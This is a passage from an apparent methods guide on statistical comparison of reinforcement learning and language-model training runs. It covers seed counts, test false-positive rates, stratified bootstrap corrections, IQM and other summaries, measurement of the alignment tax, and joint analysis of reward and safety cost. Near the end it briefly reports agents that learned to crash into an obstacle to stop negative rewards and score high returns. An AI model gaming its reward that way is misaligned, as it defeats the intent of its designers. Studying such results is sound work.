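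Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested six methods more thoroughly. They ran SAC and the similar algorithm TD3 192 times each on HalfCheetah, and added simulated scores from bell-shaped, two-peaked and lopsided distributions. To measure false positives, they shifted two distributions to the same centre, drew a few scores from each, ran the test at the 5% level and repeated this 1,000 times.

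| Test | False positives | Their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Near 5%, but about 10% if one distribution is lopsided | Use it, with a stricter threshold such as 0.01 when in doubt |
| Bootstrap interval | Far above 5% with 40 runs or fewer | Never use it below 50 runs |
| Permutation test | Far above 5% with fewer than 5 runs | Never use it below 10 runs |
| Rank tests | Often above 10% if the two distributions differ in shape or spread | Check the assumptions first |

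Rank tests replace each score with its position in the sorted list of all scores. Many textbooks recommend them for data that do not follow a bell curve, but the tests assume that the two distributions have the same shape. A safety mechanism can easily make the shapes differ, for example by preventing the occasional disastrous run. When one distribution is lopsided and the other symmetric, adding runs increases the false-positive rate.

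The warning about permutation tests probably reflects how this study implemented the test. Two runs per agent give four scores, which can be split into two pairs in only three ways. A p-value that counts the observed split is therefore at least 1/3, so the test cannot reach significance with so few runs. Yet with two runs per agent and a true gap of half a standard deviation, the study's permutation test detected the gap 30% of the time, against 5% for the t-test. It apparently declared a difference whenever the observed split was the most extreme of the three, which happens by chance in a third of experiments. Counting the observed split avoids this error.

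The study's power figures for Welch's test agree well with the formula. These are for bell-shaped scores with equal spread and separate seeds:

| Runs per agent | Gap of 0.5 standard deviations | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |
| 50 | 69% | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | – | – |

Colas and colleagues recommend about 100, 20 and 5 to 10 runs for these three gaps, while the formula gives 64, 17 and 6. Their first number is well above 64 because they tested 50 and 100 runs but nothing in between.

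In one comparison, SAC beat TD3 by 0.93 standard deviations. The estimated number of runs needed to detect this difference was 10 to 15 per algorithm, although the sample-size formula gives about 20. Even a clear difference between two well-known algorithms is therefore hard to establish with five runs each. If the algorithms share seeds, a paired t-test replaces Welch's t-test.

### How intervals narrow on safe-RL tasks

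Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of seeds affects the uncertainty of scores on their benchmark, CRAX. They trained seven safe methods and unconstrained PPO with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight tasks. They computed the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, the distance from its centre to either end, as a percentage of the mean score. The half-width averaged about 90% across tasks with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The hardest tasks still had half-widths of about 30% with 20 seeds, because some runs failed to learn a useful policy.

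They conclude that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and use ten. But the confidence interval narrows steeply over the first few runs partly because of the t-formula. If the runs' standard deviation stays the same, the half-width of a 95% interval is 9.0 standard deviations with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.24 with five and 0.47 with twenty. Going from five runs to twenty still makes the interval less than half as wide, which matters if the performance gap is small.

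Each percentage describes the uncertainty in a single method's score, averaged over eight methods and over both reward and safety cost. The gap between two agents' scores is usually less certain than either score when the agents use separate seeds. On Point Goal, one of the easiest tasks, the half-width is about 5% with ten seeds. If 5% holds for the reward alone, the average returns of PPO and PPO-Lagrangian are each uncertain by about 1.8, and the gap of −2.3 between them is about as large as the half-width of the gap's interval.

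On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. This is likely when runs fail occasionally. If one run in ten fails, 73% of three-run experiments contain no failures, so their narrow intervals reflect only successful runs. Only 12% of 20-run experiments would miss the failures. A small pilot can miss them too, so its standard deviation may be far too low. The table of pilot sizes, which assumes a bell curve, does not account for this.

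### More runs or more test episodes

The same computing time can pay for more training runs or for more test episodes of each trained agent. Let C be the cost of training one agent and c the cost of one test episode. As before, σ_b is the standard deviation between runs and σ_e the standard deviation between episodes. For a fixed budget, the typical error of the average is smallest when the number of test episodes per run is

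$$m^* = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}}$$

Suppose σ_b = 4, σ_e = 10, and testing is expensive, as it might be on a real robot, so that training one agent costs as much as 50 test episodes. The formula gives 18 test episodes per run. With a budget worth 2,000 test episodes per agent type, the options compare as follows:

| Test episodes per run | Training runs | Typical error of the average return |
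|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 1.72 |
| 18 | 29 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 13 | 1.14 |
| 950 | 2 | 2.84 |

In a simulator, training usually takes far more compute than testing. A training run of 500 million steps takes about as much compute as 500,000 test episodes of 1,000 steps, and the formula then gives about 1,800 test episodes per run. But using 1,800 episodes instead of the 128 that CRAX uses would reduce the error by only 2%. About a hundred episodes per run is usually enough, and the rest of the compute should go to training.

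If the agents use separate seeds, the runs should be split in proportion to each agent's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 6 and 2 and a total of 40 runs, a split of 30 and 10 gives the estimated performance gap a variance of 1.6, compared with 2.0 for an equal split.

### Adding runs after seeing the results

A researcher who gets p = 0.08 from ten pairs of runs may want to train ten more. Repeating this until p falls below 0.05 inflates the false-positive rate, because each new test is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. With equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the overall false-positive rate is about 14% for five tests and 19% for ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

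*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives a mild and openly reported example of adding runs partway through an experiment. The researchers trained language models on rewards from two answer keys, one written by a language model and one correct. They ran three seeds per key, then added three more because three were too few for their test to reach significance. The result is still convincing because the best of the six runs with the model-written key scored 0.764, while the worst with the correct key scored 0.904. If the difference had been smaller, adding runs would have been a real problem.

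Experimenters can add runs in stages if they fix the number of tests in advance and use a significance threshold stricter than 0.05 at each one. For five equally spaced tests, requiring p < 0.016 every time keeps the overall false-positive rate at about 5%. *AdaStop* (2023) provides a staged procedure for deep reinforcement learning. It uses permutation tests, so it does not assume that results follow a bell curve, and it corrects for comparing more than two agents. When the difference between agents is large, the experiment can end after the first stage.

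Adding runs until the confidence interval reaches a planned width is much safer than adding them until it excludes zero, because the width rule does not depend on the size or sign of the performance gap. The final interval will still be slightly too narrow, since the experiment tends to stop when the results happen to vary little. Requiring at least ten pairs of runs limits this effect.

### Language models and error bars over test questions

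Training a large language model with reinforcement learning can be so expensive that researchers train only one model per condition. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, reports its full tables of results from one seed and uses three seeds for only a few representative settings.

Safety training can make a language model worse at other tasks. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that such training restored the safety of reasoning models but reduced their reasoning ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this loss, often called the alignment tax, as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A positive tax is therefore a negative reward gap. A fair baseline would get the same amount of further training without the safety part, as with two continuations from a shared checkpoint.

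Papers often attach an error bar to such scores, but it usually covers only the choice of test questions. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the standard error from the questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

If a model gets 76% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is 1.35 percentage points and the 95% interval is ±2.6 points. With 10,000 questions, the interval would be ±0.8 points. Neither interval includes the standard deviation between training runs, σ_b, which extra questions, like extra test episodes, do not change. Testing the model on ten benchmarks instead of one does not help either, because all ten scores come from the same training run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) computes its intervals for capability loss by resampling test questions, so they also leave out this variation.

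Training noise can add more error to a score than the test questions do. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting score differences between versions of their training data. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and this 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been interpreting. They estimate that training noise was about twice the error from the test questions.

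The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If 4.4 is accurate, they would have needed about 11 runs per version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2. They lacked the resources for either. Much of the bad run's shortfall seems to come from formatting, because it omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Other measures hardly changed between seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

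Their training was supervised, meaning the model imitated example answers. With reinforcement learning, results can vary even more between runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained one model 16 times on stored answers with random rewards. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average, but the best run ended at 80%. Anyone who had trained only that run would have reported a gain of 66.5 points.

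### Studies that repeat the training

Several 2026 studies trained language models more than once per condition, usually three times. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents with two ways of assigning credit for success. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code. *LODESTAR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the prompts of a question-answering model, and *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) used it to adjust an image in the model's input.

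| Study | Training | Runs per condition | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised, 36 billion parameters | 3 | 4.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 8 billion | 3 | 0.25 and 1.04 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 14 billion | 3 | 0.12 and 1.53 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
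| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| *LODESTAR* | Reinforcement learning of prompts | 3 | 0.5 |
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | Reinforcement learning of an image, tool-use task | 3 | 7.4 |

The standard deviations range from 0.12 to 7.4 points, so one study's value is a poor estimate of another's. Each also comes from only three runs and could be off by a factor of six.

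Three runs can be enough to detect a large effect. Zhao and colleagues matched their runs by seed and found gains of 4.67, 6.33 and 6.75 points with the smaller model, for a paired 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.6 on the mean gain. With the larger model, the gains were 8.62, 10.14 and 11.91, and the interval was 6.1 to 14.3. Because all the runs continue from one checkpoint, these intervals apply only to that starting point. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) states the same limit for its own results, where the seeds vary only the last stage of training.

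No published study of the capability lost to safety training appears to repeat that training across random seeds and give an interval for the loss. Some report a different kind of repetition:

- *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results from "multiple runs", but these are five executions of each trained model, not five trainings.
- *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) averages eight answers per reasoning question, which reduces the luck in each answer but not the luck in training.
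- *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) comes closest, with three safety fine-tunings of one model. Its "seeds" are different sets of starting examples, not random seeds.

The helpfulness scores in that last study were 84.75%, 84.75% and 83.05%, which correspond to 50, 50 and 49 correct answers out of 59. The scores differ by only one question, so the test is too small to establish that the loss is stable. Two of the fine-tunings also have identical scores in every category but different overall scores, so at least one published number must be wrong.

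Safety constraints often cause only small losses in performance. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its safety training lowered most capability scores by less than 1%, and none by more than 2.67%. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, detecting a loss of 1 point with 80% power takes about 17 runs with the constraint and 17 without, each on a separate seed. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, it takes about 305 of each. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), which measured how reasoning degrades as alignment training gets stronger, concludes that evaluating a single seed is not enough.

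### What one run per side can support

A researcher with one safety-trained model and one baseline can estimate how those two models differ on a benchmark, with an uncertainty interval computed over its questions. That is enough to choose which of the two to release, but it provides little information about the training method's average effect. Even if safety training had no average effect, the safety-trained model would score lower than the baseline in about half of such comparisons.

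A researcher with only one run of each method can borrow σ_b from similar experiments. Two runs of the same method differ by more than 2.77σ_b only 5% of the time. If σ_b is 0.5 points, a loss of more than 1.4 points is evidence of a real effect. If σ_b is 4.4 points, the loss has to exceed 12.2 points. A loss of 2.67 points would therefore be evidence only in the first case, and the two runs alone can't show which case applies.

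*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for some measurements, such as generation speed, when the variation within the run is small. It does not accept one seed as evidence of a 2-point gain in accuracy or of a method's stability. The distinction is sensible because speed depends little on what the model happened to learn, not because the variation within the run is small.

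Extra baseline runs help even if there is only one safety-trained model. With five baseline runs whose standard deviation is s, a sixth run of the same method should fall within 3.04s of their mean 95% of the time. A safety-trained model that scores below that range has probably lost performance, assuming both methods vary equally. If s is 1 point, four extra baseline runs make it possible to detect a loss of more than about 3 points. The size of the average loss remains uncertain, because the single safety-trained run may have been unusually good or bad.

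## Computing intervals across several tasks

A safety benchmark usually has several tasks, and researchers often report one average over all of them. Each task adds runs, so the average reward gap can be fairly precise even when the gap on any single task is not. The average still needs a confidence interval, which many published comparisons omit.

### The Atari 100k reanalysis

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this omission matters. It studied Atari 100k, a benchmark in which agents learn each of 26 Atari games from 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs per game. Researchers scaled each game's scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, then typically compared algorithms by their median scaled score across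 the games.

The researchers trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game. With some additional runs, the total came to 18,200 runs and at least 2,400 days of GPU time. They then repeatedly drew a few runs from each hundred to see which medians other teams could have obtained with the same algorithms.

Some published rankings were unreliable. OTR and CURL both had higher published medians than DER, but the new runs suggest that DER is better than OTR. CURL's developers had reported the best of ten evaluations during training, and under the same rule DER scored far above CURL's published result. The developers of another algorithm, SUNRISE, had picked the best of eight settings separately for each game, which explains much of its reported gain over DER. An interval would not have exposed the problems with CURL and SUNRISE, because the published scores measured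 different things.

Other rankings were uncertain. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for SPR's advantage over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18. SPR's advantage over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs either, but became significant with more.

Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed published results on six robot-control tasks. They found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on, and called many of these improvements spurious. Overlapping intervals are not enough to show that an improvement is spurious. With too few runs, SPR's advantage over DER would have looked spurious too.

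### The stratified bootstrap step by step

The bootstrap uses the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs an algorithm could produce. In the stratified version, the analyst redraws runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its weight. For one agent with n runs on each of M tasks, the procedure is:

1. On each task, draw n runs at random from the n observed ones, with replacement. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
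2. Compute the summary, such as the mean, from all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 repetitions for routine use, and Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000. More repetitions make the calculation more stable but add no information about the algorithm.

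For a reward gap in a paired design, the analyst draws seeds instead of single runs, and each drawn seed brings the returns of both agents. Let H_m and L_m be a high and a low reference return for task m, fixed in advance. The normalised gap for seed i is

$$D_{m,i} = \frac{Y_{1,m,i} - Y_{0,m,i}}{H_m - L_m}$$

If s(m,1), …, s(m,n) are the seeds drawn for task m, one resample gives the average gap

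$$\hat\Delta^{*} = \frac{1}{M\,n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_{m,\,s(m,j)}$$

Here are invented gaps for four tasks with three seeds each:

| Task | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| C | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

The average gap is −0.06. Suppose the first resample draws seeds 1, 1 and 3 on task A, seeds 2, 3 and 3 on task B, each seed once on task C, and seeds 1, 1 and 2 on task D. The task means become −0.090, −0.033, −0.150 and 0.027, and their average is −0.062. Over many resamples, the middle 95% of these averages range from about −0.079 to −0.041.

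If the agents trained on separate seeds, the analyst redraws each agent's runs independently and then subtracts. The gap needs its own interval whether or not the agents share seeds, because checking whether the two agents' separate intervals overlap is a much weaker test. With separate seeds and equal standard errors, the agents' 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92 times one agent's standard error, while a 95% interval for the gap excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.77 times that standard error.

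Pairing runs by seed probably would not have helped on Atari 100k. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice on the same 100 seeds and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. They attribute the small correlation to the graphics processors.

### Why three runs give intervals that are too narrow

Since the order of the draws does not matter, n runs allow

$$\binom{2n-1}{n}$$

distinct resamples. Three runs allow 10 and five allow 126.

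With three runs on one task, a 95% bootstrap interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time if scores are symmetric around the mean. The chance of drawing the lowest run three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the interval is always the lowest run, and the upper end is likewise always the highest. The interval therefore misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time with symmetric scores.

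Combining tasks removes part of the problem. Four tasks with 10 resamples each allow 10,000 combinations, so the averages no longer fall on a handful of values. But the bootstrap also underestimates the variation within each task, because it measures each run's distance from the observed mean instead of the true one. This makes the standard error of an average too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

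Hesterberg stresses that n here is the number of observations in each stratum, not the total. For example, staff at a British government department wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating that had only two people per stratum. Their standard errors would have been 29% too small, however many strata there were.

The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true mean if scores follow a bell curve. The last column assumes many tasks that contribute equally to the average.

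| Runs per task | Distinct resamples per task | Standard error too small by | True coverage, one task | True coverage, many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 18% | 75% | 89% |
| 5 | 126 | 11% | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 5% | 90% | 94% |

Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in real scores. They drew small sets of runs from 200 runs of DER, computed an interval from each set, and checked how often it contained the value from all 200. Intervals for the median and IQM over all games were too narrow with three runs and about right with ten. Intervals for single games were less reliable, and for many games they contained the value too rarely even with 30 runs. Scores on most of the games were skewed, had extreme values or had several peaks.

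*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) still uses three runs on each of 56 Atari tasks and computes stratified bootstrap intervals from them with 50,000 resamples. The standard error of an average over tasks remains 18% too small in such a design.

### Corrected bootstraps and t-intervals

Hesterberg describes two easy corrections. The first draws n − 1 runs from each task instead of n. The second, which he calls the bootknife, leaves out one run at random and then draws n from the rest. Both give the correct standard error for a mean, though not necessarily for other summaries.

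Neither correction allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error. A t-interval does. With s_m for the standard deviation of the gaps on task m, it is

$$\hat\Delta \pm t_{\nu}\,\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m^2}{n}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{(n-1)\big(\sum_m s_m^2\big)^2}{\sum_m s_m^4}$$

The degrees of freedom ν range from n − 1, if one task supplies all the variation, to M(n − 1), if all tasks vary equally. In the four-task example, ν is about 7, so the multiplier is 2.35. The three methods give these intervals for the average gap of −0.06:

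| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary stratified bootstrap | −0.079 to −0.041 |
| Bootstrap drawing two runs per task | −0.083 to −0.037 |
| t-interval | −0.088 to −0.032 |

The ordinary bootstrap interval is about a third narrower than the t-interval. The t-interval is the better default for a mean gap from fewer than ten runs per task. The IQM has no equally simple interval formula, so a corrected bootstrap is more practical for it. For three runs, Agarwal and colleagues suggest another option, setting a higher nominal level. For an average over many tasks, a nominal 98.4% interval would then have about 95% coverage.

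None of these methods works well when scores are strongly skewed. In Hesterberg's simulations with skewed data, the intervals from every method he tried missed the true mean too often on the side of the long tail. The best method was the bootstrap-t, which divides the error in each resample by that resample's own standard error, but it still needed about 100 observations to be accurate.

### When to redraw seeds jointly across tasks

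Resampling seeds independently for each task is correct if every score comes from its own training run, because seed 1 on task A and seed 1 on task B are then separately trained agents. If one trained agent supplies the scores on several tasks, as when a language model is evaluated on ten tests, independent resampling is wrong because a bad training run may lower many scores at once. The analyst should then resample whole seeds, keeping each seed's scores on all tasks together, for both the constrained and the unconstrained agent.

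If the gaps on any two tasks have a correlation r across seeds, the variance of their average is larger than independent redrawing suggests by a factor of

$$1 + (M-1)\,r$$

With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the interval should be about 2.3 times as wide. Redrawing seeds jointly across tasks also brings back the full small-sample problem, because three seeds allow only 10 distinct resamples however many tasks there are.

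In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which jointly resamples seeds and test examples to compare language models. They trained BERT from 25 seeds, then trained each copy further on text with the genders of pronouns swapped. They compared the copies before and after this extra training, using the same resampled seeds and examples for both versions. The extra training reduced a measure of gender bias by 0.162 (p = 0.001).

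They then compared these models with 25 others that had trained on the altered text from the start. The second group's bias was lower by 0.064 (p = 0.132). When they resampled only the seeds and treated the test examples as fixed, the p-value fell to 0.005. Similarly, when reinforcement-learning agents share a fixed set of test layouts, the analyst has to resample the layouts as well as the seeds if the result should hold for new layouts.

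### These tasks or new ones

The stratified bootstrap keeps the set of tasks fixed, so its interval estimates how much the gap would vary if someone repeated the training on the same tasks. It does not cover the gap on tasks outside the benchmark.

In the four-task example, the t-interval for these tasks runs from −0.088 to −0.032, so the safety mechanism clearly reduces their average return. To generalise to new tasks, we have to treat the four task means as the only observations. Their standard deviation is 0.067, which gives a standard error of 0.033 and, with 3 degrees of freedom, an interval from −0.166 to 0.046. This interval includes zero, so we can't tell from these four tasks whether the mechanism would also reduce average return on others.

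Extra seeds barely narrow this second interval, because most of its width comes from real differences between tasks. Computing it also means treating the tasks as a random sample from some larger set. Benchmark designers choose tasks deliberately, so the interval is only a rough guide to new tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled tasks as well as runs on 55 Atari games, the intervals became much wider.

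D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, address the same problem in a benchmark with more levels, which tests agents that operate mobile apps through the screen. Each app has several scenarios, each scenario has several configurations (such as different data or visual themes), and the agent attempts each configuration several times. Redrawing only the attempts makes the interval far too narrow, because it misses the variation between scenarios and between configurations. They therefore redraw all three levels within each app. They chose the 15 apps by hand and keep them fixed, so the interval applies only to those apps.

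### Mean, median, IQM and other summaries

An interval describes the uncertainty in one particular summary, and different summaries of the same runs can leave very different impressions. Suppose eight pairs of runs, two on each of four tasks, give these normalised gaps:

−0.90, −0.20, −0.15, −0.12, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.02

Here −0.90 means that the constrained agent lost 90% of the reference range.

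| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of all eight, divided by eight | −0.19 |
| Median | Average of the two middle values | −0.11 |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Drop the two lowest and two highest, average the other four | −0.105 |
| Mean of the worst quarter | Average of the two lowest | −0.55 |
| Share of pairs with a gain | One gain, plus half for the tie | 19% |

The IQM doesn't reflect how large the loss was in the run that lost 90%. It would still be −0.105 if that run had lost only 21%, while the mean would improve from −0.19 to −0.10.

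The mean is the natural summary if losses add up, as they would for a company that runs many robots. It counts every run and matches the reward gap defined at the start. But one task with an unusual scale can dominate it. In the reanalysis of 55 Atari games, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean over all 55.

The median resists such outliers but ignores most of the data. An agent could score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing the median. Papers usually take the median of the task averages, which is biased when there are few runs. SPR's expected median on Atari 100k differed by 0.03 between using 5 runs and using 100, more than a third of its advantage over DrQ. The median is also imprecise. When Agarwal and colleagues artificially raised an algorithm's scores by 10%, they needed 100 runs per game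 to establish the improvement from medians.

They recommend the IQM, which averages the middle half of the runs, because it resists outliers and gives much narrower intervals than the median. Patterson and colleagues agree that it suits large collections of tasks, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible. But they object to using it for the runs of one algorithm on one task, because the runs it discards may be real failures. In their tests of DQN, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff in every episode, and others flew their spacecraft away instead of landing it.

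An experimenter can also compute the IQM of a reward gap in two ways, by subtracting the baseline's IQM from the constrained agent's or by taking the IQM of the per-seed gaps, and the results can differ. Suppose the baseline scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on four seeds, while the constrained agent scores 0.1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The baseline's IQM is 0.7 and the constrained agent's is 0.4, a difference of −0.3. But the four gaps are −0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and their IQM is 0. With the mean, both methods give −0.225. An experimenter who uses the IQM has to state which method they used.

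A performance profile avoids choosing a single number. It is a curve of the share of runs that score above each threshold τ. For K runs with scores x_k,

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\,\#\{k : x_k > \tau\}$$

In the example with eight gaps, the profile is 7/8 at τ = −0.25, so one pair in eight lost more than a quarter of the reference range. Profiles also show when a ranking depends on the threshold. On the 55 Atari games, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow that scored above twice the human level, but fewer above most lower thresholds.

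The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one agent beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. With n runs per agent, the analyst compares all n² combinations on each task, counts ties as half, and averages over tasks. A result of 50% means neither agent tends to win. This measure needs no common scale across tasks, but it ignores the size of each win. A mechanism that gains slightly in nine comparisons and fails disastrously in the tenth scores 90%. The table's share of pairs with a gain is a paired version of this measure.

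### Showing the worst runs

A safety report should show the worst runs alongside any average. People often add a safety mechanism to prevent rare disasters, and a constrained agent that occasionally learns nothing useful may itself cause trouble in deployment. Up to a quarter of the runs can fail this way without the IQM reflecting how poorly they did. The mean of the worst quarter, which Agarwal and colleagues offer for tracking progress on hard tasks, measures these runs directly. With only a few dozen runs, plotting every one is even better.

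The bootstrap cannot give a sensible interval for the single worst run, because a resample never contains a run worse than the worst one observed. Hesterberg warns that the bootstrap fails altogether for extremes. A tolerance bound is more useful. The chance that n runs all avoid the worst 10% of possible outcomes is 0.9ⁿ, which is 4.7% for 29 runs. With 29 runs on one task, we can be about 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs will do better than the worst one seen.

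Rare failures can also make a confidence interval for the mean inaccurate. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs on Puddle World scored very poorly, so an experiment with ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of them. In one such experiment, four of the intervals they computed from the same ten runs did not contain the true mean. Bootstrap intervals became accurate at about 20 runs.

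### Uncertainty from dividing by the baseline

The formula for D above uses fixed reference returns. Papers that instead divide by the baseline's average return, as in Safety Gym's scores, add the error in that average to the result. If Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average returns of the constrained agent and the baseline, SE₁ and SE₀ are their standard errors and ρ is the correlation between paired runs, the standard error of the ratio R = Ȳ₁/Ȳ₀ is approximately

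$$\mathrm{SE}(R) \approx |R|\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SE}_1^2}{\bar Y_1^2} + \frac{\mathrm{SE}_0^2}{\bar Y_0^2} - \frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_0}{\bar Y_1 \bar Y_0}}$$

Suppose the constrained agent averages 18 and the baseline 20, each over five runs on separate seeds with a standard deviation of 4. The ratio is 0.90. Treating 20 as exact gives a standard error of 0.089, while the full formula gives 0.120, about a third larger.

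To include this uncertainty in a bootstrap, the analyst recomputes the baseline's average in every resample:

$$\hat\Delta^{*}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{\bar Y^{*}_{1,m}}{\bar Y^{*}_{0,m}} - 1\right)$$

The stars mark averages over the redrawn runs. In a paired design, both averages come from the same drawn seeds. In the five pairs from the section on shared seeds, the baseline averaged 26.0 and the constrained agent 22.3, a loss of 14.2%. One resample might draw seed 4 twice, seeds 1, 2 and 5 once each, and seed 3 not at all. Both agents did badly on seed 4, so the averages fall to 24.1 and 20.8, and the loss is 13.6%. Dividing 20.8 by the original 26.0 would give a loss of about 20%, because the extra draw of seed 4 would lower only the numerator. Keeping the divisor fixed can therefore make an interval too wide as well as too narrow.

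Recomputing the baseline does not stabilise a ratio whose divisor is close to zero. If the baseline's true average is 4 and its standard error is 1.79, the measured average will be below 1 in about 5% of experiments, which more than quadruples the normalised score. The interval then becomes extremely wide.

For a ratio, the choice of interval can change the conclusion. Hesterberg compares the risk of heart disease in people with high and low blood pressure. A t-interval for the ratio of the two risks runs from 0.89 to 3.31 and includes 1, which would mean no difference. A t-interval for the logarithm of the ratio, converted back, runs from 1.25 to 3.51 and excludes 1. The percentile bootstrap gives 1.31 to 3.70 on either scale, so an analyst cannot change the result by switching scales.

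Papers using Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games, commonly divided each game's score by PPO's score, so a few games with very high ratios dominated the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalizing with fixed references instead, which for Procgen are each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores.

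## Judging reward and safety together

A reward gap is useful only if we also know how safe the constrained agent was. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained agents to drive around an obstacle to a goal, with a negative reward at every step. PPO and PPO-Lagrangian both learned to crash into the obstacle as fast as possible, which stopped the negative rewards early and produced a high return. Both agents crashed in practically every episode, but would have looked successful to anyone comparing only returns.

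Measured safety, like measured return, is an estimate from a limited number of training runs, and the errors in the two estimates are often correlated. An experimenter therefore has to analyse them together.

### When the average passes and a run fails

Suppose five runs of a constrained agent have safety costs of 10, 12, 14, 15 and 60, and the limit is 25. The average is 22.2, so the algorithm appears to meet the limit even though one of the five runs produced an agent with more than twice the permitted cost.

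The constraint J_c(π) ≤ d applies to a policy, and every training run produces its own policy. Averaging J_c over five runs lets four safe agents make up for an unsafe one. That makes sense for a company that will deploy all five and cares about the total number of unsafe events, but not for someone who will train and use only one agent.

The five costs have a standard deviation of 21.2 and their average has a standard error of 9.5, so the 95% interval for the average runs from about −4 to 49. Safety cost can't be negative, which suggests that the normal distribution assumed by the t-formula fits these data badly. In any case, five runs like these cannot establish that the algorithm's average cost is below 25.

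### Dropping unsafe runs before averaging

Discarding the unsafe run and averaging the returns of the others can make the constraint appear to lower returns more. Suppose the five returns, in the same order, are 15, 16, 17, 17 and 25, and the unconstrained baseline averages 20. The constrained agent averages 18 over all five runs, a gap of −2, but only 16.25 without the unsafe run, a gap of −3.75. The gap widens because the unsafe agent got the highest return by cutting through the hazards.

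The bias can also go the other way. If the unsafe agents learned nothing and move aimlessly among the hazards, dropping them hides training failures and makes the safety mechanism seem to reduce performance less than it does.

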